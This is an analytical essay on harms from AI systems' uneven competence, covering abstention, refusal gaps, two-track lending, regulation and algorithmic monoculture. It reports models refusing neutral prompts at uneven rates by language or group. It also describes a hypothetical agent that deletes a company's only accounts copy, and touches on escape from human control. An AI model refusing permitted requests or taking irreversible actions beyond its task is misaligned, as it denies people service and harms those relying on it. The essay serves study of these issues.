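A general-purpose chatbot has no natural equivalent of "city streets only", because people can ask it anything. Its developer can't list every kind of request, let alone write a safety case for each one. But a company that builds a product on the same model can set a narrower domain. A post office could offer an assistant that only tracks parcels and explains postage rates, and test it thoroughly on those two jobs.

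Keeping the assistant within that domain is harder than keeping a car off freeways. The car can look up its location, but the assistant needs a filter that classifies questions by topic, and the filter can make mistakes. For example, a customer who asks whether a parcel of insulin will still be usable after two days in a hot van is asking about both a delivery and medicine. The most reliable restrictions limit what the assistant can do, such as giving it access to tracking records but no way to issue refunds.

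**Model and system cards.** A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it did. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2019 and recommended reporting results separately for relevant groups and conditions. A system card covers the whole product, including its filters and tools. These documents partly serve as a domain statement and a safety case, but a list of test scores isn't an argument that the product is safe for a particular use. Stanford HAI's findings also suggest that the documents don't always include results by group.

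Reporting success rates by task category lets buyers calculate an average for their own work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks and 25% of complex inference coding. A company whose work is 70% checks and 30% inference coding could expect a success rate of 0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 63%. With the proportions reversed, it could expect about 41%. This assumes that the company's jobs in each category resemble OpenAI's.

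**Staged release.** California requires makers of self-driving cars to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that each stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles. That is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are consistent with a rate as high as 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the insurance institute's study.

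AI developers can also start with a small group of users. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. But early users may not represent later ones. If a chatbot's first users are programmers, their reports won't reveal much about how it answers questions on tenancy law. Staged release also works best when the developer can still withdraw the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can restrict it for everyone at once, as Waymo did with its fleet, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them for anyone to download.

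**Monitoring for drift.** Both the system and the cases it handles can change after release. If a supplier updates the model, or someone edits the instructions that accompany each question, old test results may no longer apply. In Salem and colleagues' experiment, changing only the prompt nearly tripled the error rate among a model's answers. The basic precaution is to rerun a fixed set of tests after every change and regularly check a fresh sample of real cases.

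A check on the average can miss a new weak area. Suppose staff at the post office mark 200 random answers from the assistant each week, and about 5%, or 10 answers, are usually wrong. By chance, the count will often be anywhere from 5 to 15. If the error rate for a group that makes up 1% of questions jumps from 5% to 50%, the expected total rises only from 10 to 10.9, and nobody will notice. If staff have thought to track that group, they can mark 50 answers from it instead and expect 25 errors rather than the previous two or three.

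Chatbot errors are also harder to notice than driving errors. Other drivers see a robotaxi in a closed lane and film it, but someone who believes an invented answer has no reason to report it. A company that relies on complaints will therefore miss the most convincing errors.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties of this kind on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act requires:

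- accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose, with the accuracy levels stated in the instructions for use
- training and test data that represent the people the system is meant for
- where appropriate, information about performance for specific groups of people
- a plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life
- reports of serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days

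The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. A provider can comply with the duty to inform by disclosing that its system does worse for one group, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still forbid using the system.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Anyone relying on these duties needs to check whether the later dates apply to their system.

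The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their tests and explain a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The rules do not include a general duty to publish error rates by language, user group or type of task.

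American rules for medical devices are more specific in some areas. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no single accuracy standard for AI devices, but it does regulate how software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease is tested. The test set must contain enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other relevant diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance and its uncertainty in each. This requirement would have pushed manufacturers to find a performance gap like the one between collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain, provided that someone had recognised the drain as important. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends reporting subgroup results for a wider range of AI devices, but guidance isn't binding.

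Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Since 2 February 2026, FDA quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, under which manufacturers collect feedback on devices in use and apply it to their risk management. A 2022 law also lets the FDA approve planned software changes in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. A manufacturer can then repair a weak area without a new application if the repair stays within the approved plan.

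## Can uneven competence do harm even when weak areas are known and handled?

The safeguards described so far can reduce a system's errors, but the remaining errors may fall mostly on one group of people. That group may also wait longer for an answer or not get one.

### Abstention can widen gaps

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied how abstention affects the group for which a classifier is least accurate. They had classifiers abstain on the cases where their confidence was lowest, using five datasets on which models tend to rely on a misleading clue.

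| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the classifier answers less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Recognise hair colour in photographs | The person's gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Find fluid around the lungs on X-rays | A chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
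| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Each group combined a right answer with a clue, such as waterbirds on land. In the X-ray data, one group was patients with fluid around the lungs but no device, much like the patients with untreated collapsed lungs described earlier.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained on more cases, so a manager who watched only the average would have concluded that abstention was working. On MultiNLI, abstention did help every group. But when the classifier answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

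On CelebA, abstention made the worst group's results worse. The more confident the classifier was about someone in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

To check whether the worst group's higher initial error rate explained the gaps, Jones and colleagues calculated what would happen if each threshold kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, regardless of group. The worst group would have done substantially better this way than with the real classifiers, where the thresholds mainly helped groups that were already doing well.

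### Why confident errors survive

Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence in an answer if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining below a confidence threshold removes the answers with margins near zero and leaves the confident ones, both right and wrong. This helps a group only if its doubtful answers contain a larger share of errors than its confident ones.

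Misleading clues can produce such confident errors, as with the chest drains. A classifier that associates water with waterbirds may label a duck on a lawn as a landbird with high confidence.

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the system answers only when its confidence is at least 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 88% on the scale Jones and colleagues use.

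| Group's average margin | Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy with the threshold | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetrical curves, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below 50%. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. The proof doesn't cover Waterbirds or the X-rays, where the worst group's margins were lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors. Its accuracy started above 50%, rose, and then fell.

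### Equal accuracy first

Since abstention tends to magnify existing gaps, Jones and colleagues tried to close them before adding a threshold. They trained with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training cases, so a classifier can do well by getting better at common, easy cases. Group DRO instead minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error.

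The resulting classifiers had much more similar accuracy across groups, and more similar margins. Abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, about as quickly as the random scheme would have, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays.

Developers need group labels for the training cases, but the classifier can then be used without them. Like group-wise guarantees, the method therefore protects only groups that someone has identified.

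Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a classifier that withholds predictions that look unfair as well as those that are uncertain. Among the cases it still answered, error rates and rates of favourable decisions differed less between groups. For systems that predict a number, such as a price, *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) shows that every group benefits from abstention if the features the system extracts from each case contain everything that group membership could reveal about the answer.

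Without such measures, abstention may leave outcomes as unequal as before. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods that combine fairness with uncertainty estimates, found that abstention lowered the error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

Most of these methods check for fairness only among the cases the system answers, which leaves out the people whose cases it declines. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that confidence-based abstention disproportionately affects small subgroups, and that researchers usually check only broad groups. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) lets an operator set the abstention rate for each group, but it assumes that whoever takes over the declined cases will treat them accurately and fairly, which is a strong assumption given the evidence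 on fallbacks.

### Whom language models decline

Jones and colleagues tested an early language model, BERT, on the two of their datasets that consist of text. Salem and colleagues showed that separate thresholds for chatbots can protect groups of questions, but those groups were subjects and difficulty levels, not groups of people.

There is more research on refusals, where a model declines a request because it seems harmful or inappropriate. The reason is different, but the user still gets no answer. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person".

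*VISTA* (2026) tested six models on questions about people in photographs. Qwen2-VL declined to answer about 51% of the time when the person was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. Phi-3.5-Vision declined 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models declined at most 2.2% of the time for any group. *VIBE* (2026), a test of 12 models that take spoken questions, found no substantial difference in refusals by gender or accent. Uneven refusal therefore seems to be a fault of particular models that developers can avoid.

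A refusal can protect a group rather than disadvantage it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at harmful requests aimed at particular groups. Models tended to refuse more often when the target was a historically marginalised group, such as transgender people, so the groups with lower refusal rates had less protection.

### Slower service for one group

Suppose all 200 of system B's weak cases are loan applications from one group of people. The bank knows this and passes them to a loan officer who never makes a mistake, so no wrong decision reaches anyone. But the other 800 applicants get an answer within a minute, while the 200 wait a week and have to send in extra documents. Some of them lose a house to a faster buyer. If the bank has no loan officer to spare, it may refuse them instead.

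*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a two-track process. Lenders often have thinner or less reliable records on groups that banks have historically excluded, so a model is more often uncertain about people in those groups. Two people who are equally likely to repay may then go through different procedures because the model had less data on one person's group. The slower track also exposes applicants to loan officers' mistakes and to differences between officers.

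The two tracks may also be illegal. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can amount to indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a confidence threshold could do this, because diversion into a slower and less consistent process is itself a disadvantage. The lender could defend the threshold as a proportionate way to prevent wrong decisions, but it would need evidence that the threshold does so and that no less discriminatory method would work. The case against the lender is stronger if the low confidence comes from poor calibration that the lender could have corrected. This analysis is of hypothetical cases, and a court might disagree.

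They suggest showing the loan officer every prediction and putting a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. This keeps everyone in the same process, but it may not lead to better decisions. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human overrides of a model either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

One could go further and argue that unequal service wrongs people even when it leaves them no worse off. On this view, an institution owes equal concern to everyone it serves. If a bank could fix the weak area but doesn't because it earns little from this group, it treats their time as less important than other people's. People with smudged envelopes also wait longer at the post office, but they have less reason to complain, because the delay comes from the smudge rather than from how much the post office values them.

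Others hold that unequal treatment is bad only when and because it leaves someone worse off. On this view, the bank is accountable for the lost houses and the extra paperwork, but not merely for having two tracks.

### Equality by making things worse

Suppose the person from the earlier example, who errs 5% of the time, replaces the perfect loan officer. The 200 applicants then get 10 wrong decisions, while B makes none on the other 800. The simplest way to end this unequal service is to give everyone the worse version, which here means having the person decide all 1,000 applications.

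If the bank sends all 1,000 cases to the same person, both groups have an error rate of 5%, which is perfectly fair by a measure that compares error rates. But the group of 800 now gets 40 wrong decisions, the group of 200 still gets 10, and the queue is five times as long.

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality is achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods in machine learning do this. In cancer screening, for example, a developer could equalise detection rates by letting the system miss more tumours in the group it serves best. Some patients in that group would then miss early treatment, and no more tumours would be found in the other group. The paper argues for levelling up instead, which means improving the system for those it serves worst.

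Equalising how often each group waits can be even worse. Suppose the bank hands a random 20% of each group to the person. The person decides 40 of the 200 weak cases and gets 2 wrong, while B decides the other 160 and gets 80 wrong. The error rate for the group that the rule was meant to protect is then 41% instead of 5%.

The objection to levelling down is strongest against the view that equality is valuable in itself, but equality can also be valuable for its effects. If influential customers never use the slow track, the bank has little reason to keep it well staffed, and it may deteriorate. A single queue gives everyone a reason to demand improvements. But this is a prediction about the bank's behaviour, and it needs evidence before it can justify 40 extra wrong decisions.

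### Turned away by every system

Someone failed by one system can often go to another provider, unless that provider's system has the same weak area. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, illustrate this with three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offer. If the three pairs don't overlap, every candidate gets at least two offers, although the companies' error rates are the same.

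Toups and colleagues measured such shared failures in commercial systems from 2020 to 2022, using eleven datasets and three systems for each task. On one set of voice recordings, the three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Across the datasets, the share of cases that all three got wrong was often about half the error rate of the best system.

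Improving the systems did little to fix these cases. When one system improved, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of its competitors had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. These systems are now old, but Kim and colleagues found that newer language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that shared failures are a separate moral problem. In their view, one employer doesn't wrong an applicant merely by rejecting them for an arbitrary reason, such as a quirk in an algorithm's training data. But if most employers use the same algorithm, the same quirk can shut that person out of a whole field of work. They argue that exclusion on that scale must be justified, and that an arbitrary reason doesn't justify it.

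The people affected don't have to share a race, a sex or any other trait an auditor would check, so the algorithm can pass every test of fairness between groups and still reject the same individuals everywhere it is used. Creel and Hellman suggest switching at random between models that are about equally accurate, so that different employers reject different people.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its algorithms recommended against 42% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would explain. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with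 10 if the algorithms had decided independently.

These are rejections rather than errors, and some of the applicants may have been unsuitable for the jobs they chose. But every applicant would have got a positive recommendation for at least one of the positions in the data.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. If three people compete for two jobs, one will not get a job. Suppose both firms use the same algorithm, which ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carla third. The first firm hires Ana and the second hires Ben, even though the first firm had passed him over. If the firms use different algorithms, a different person may miss out, but it will still be only one. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination.

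This is a good reply for jobs, where the number of places is fixed, but correct diagnoses aren't scarce in that way. If every hospital's software misses the same tumour, no other patient benefits. Toups and colleagues found that dermatology models were more likely to be all correct or all wrong on darker skin, while agreement between human dermatologists did not depend on skin tone. A second opinion from another model is therefore less useful to patients with darker skin.

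Shared failures are also hard for any one operator to fix. A hospital can test its own software and provide a good fallback, but it can't tell from its records whether the patients its software fails could get a correct answer elsewhere.

### Declining on purpose

An operator can also use abstention as an excuse. Suppose a bank doesn't want customers from a certain district but can't legally reject them for living there. It could set a stricter confidence threshold for them, or train its model to report low confidence on their applications, and then send those applications to a queue that nobody works through. Each applicant would get a message that the case needs further review.

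The analysis by Sargeant and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the uncertainty estimates are honest. An auditor who can't assume that has to check the declined cases. If the model reports 60% confidence on them but its withheld answers are right 95% of the time, the reported confidence is falsely low. The auditor should also compare waiting times and final refusals across districts, because a bank can do just as much harm with honest confidence scores by understaffing the queue.

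With loans, though, the auditor may never learn which rejections were wrong, because an applicant who doesn't get a loan has no chance to show that they would have repaid it.

### Harm from strengths

The four safeguards deal with errors, so they can miss harm that comes from what a system does well. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. It may pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. For example, an AI agent told to free up storage space might write a flawless program that deletes the only copy of a company's accounts.

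That accident fits the claim quite well. The agent is weak at judging what matters to the company, and requiring a person to approve every deletion would compensate for that.

Misuse is harder to fit into a framework of compensating for weak areas, because the compensation can make the harm worse. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers already has a goal and can supply the judgment that the system lacks, so the criminal needs only the system's skill at finding flaws in software. The better the criminal is at covering the system's weak areas, the more dangerous the attack.

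A defender of the claim could answer that this harm comes from the skill itself, since an equally skilled system without weak areas could also help the criminal. But unevenness can make the skill harder to anticipate, because an average score can hide an exceptional strength as well as a weak area. Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in the ability to find software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before anyone has strengthened their defences. Testing only for weak areas would give the defenders no warning.

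Morris and colleagues also suggest that gaps in ability can make a system safer. A system that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others may be unable to carry out a long, complicated plan without people to fill in for it, which arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. If so, repairing a weak area can remove a useful limit. They suggest that uneven systems may also leave people valuable work to do, while more even systems could replace workers quickly once the systems become cheap enough. They present both ideas as hypotheses, without data on either.

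### When unseen weak areas do little harm

Bhatia's puzzle program is already a counterexample to the other half of the claim, that missing safeguards always produce harm. Useful products can be counterexamples too. The harm from an unseen weak area depends on how often such cases come up, how often the system gets them wrong, how often someone relies on the wrong answer, and how much damage this does before someone corrects it. If any of these is close to zero, the harm will usually be small.

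Suppose a phone app for searching photographs never finds dogs in snow. Nobody has tested for this, the app gives no warning, and the only fallback is scrolling. If one search in 1,000 is for a dog in snow and each failure wastes a minute, someone who searches ten times a week loses about half a minute a year. Testing for this would probably take more time than it saved.

The same weak area matters more to a sled dog breeder, who loses more than four hours a year if half their searches are for dogs in snow. If the police use the same software to look for a missing child's dog in photographs from a winter park, a failure could be serious. A developer therefore can't declare a weak area harmless without knowing who will rely on the system and for what.

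Reversible errors also do less damage if someone notices them. A misdirected letter usually comes back and a program with a missing bracket usually won't run, but a bank that wrongly rejects a good applicant may never find out.

Small errors can also add up if they keep happening to the same person. A voice assistant mishearing one song request hardly matters, but Toups and colleagues note that someone whose voice no commercial assistant can recognise has no access to the technology at all.

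### Is full compensation true by definition?

Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply to many of these counterexamples that the compensation was incomplete. The bank compensated for its model's wrong answers but not for the week of waiting. It could hire more loan officers, stop asking for extra documents or pay people for the delay. Employers who share an algorithm could give rejected applicants a way to reach a person. If those steps would remove the harm, then the harm came from a missing safeguard, as the claim implies.

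This reply is useful because it turns most of the objections into a list of things to fix, but it risks making the claim true by definition. If "compensated for" means that nobody ends up worse off, no evidence could count against the claim, because any harm would show that the compensation was incomplete.

To avoid this, defenders have to say in advance what counts as adequate compensation. They might require that every applicant gets an answer within two days, that the slow track has no higher error rate than the fast one, and that nobody has to provide extra documents. An outsider could then check whether the bank meets these standards and, separately, whether anyone is still worse off. This version of the claim could be false, for instance if the bank meets every standard but someone loses a house during the two days.

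Defenders also have to say what "worse off" is relative to. Suppose that before the bank bought its system, everyone waited a week. Now 800 applicants wait a minute and 200 still wait a week. The 200 get the same service as before, but they are worse off because they are competing for the same houses as the 800, who can now make an offer first.

Finally, the claim is about harm, and people may have a complaint even if they haven't been harmed. If equal concern matters in itself, a bank that neglects one group wrongs its members even when they lose no time, money or opportunity. Defenders of the claim can reply that this is a wrong but not a harm. The claim would then still hold, but the bank would still have to decide whether the two tracks are acceptable.
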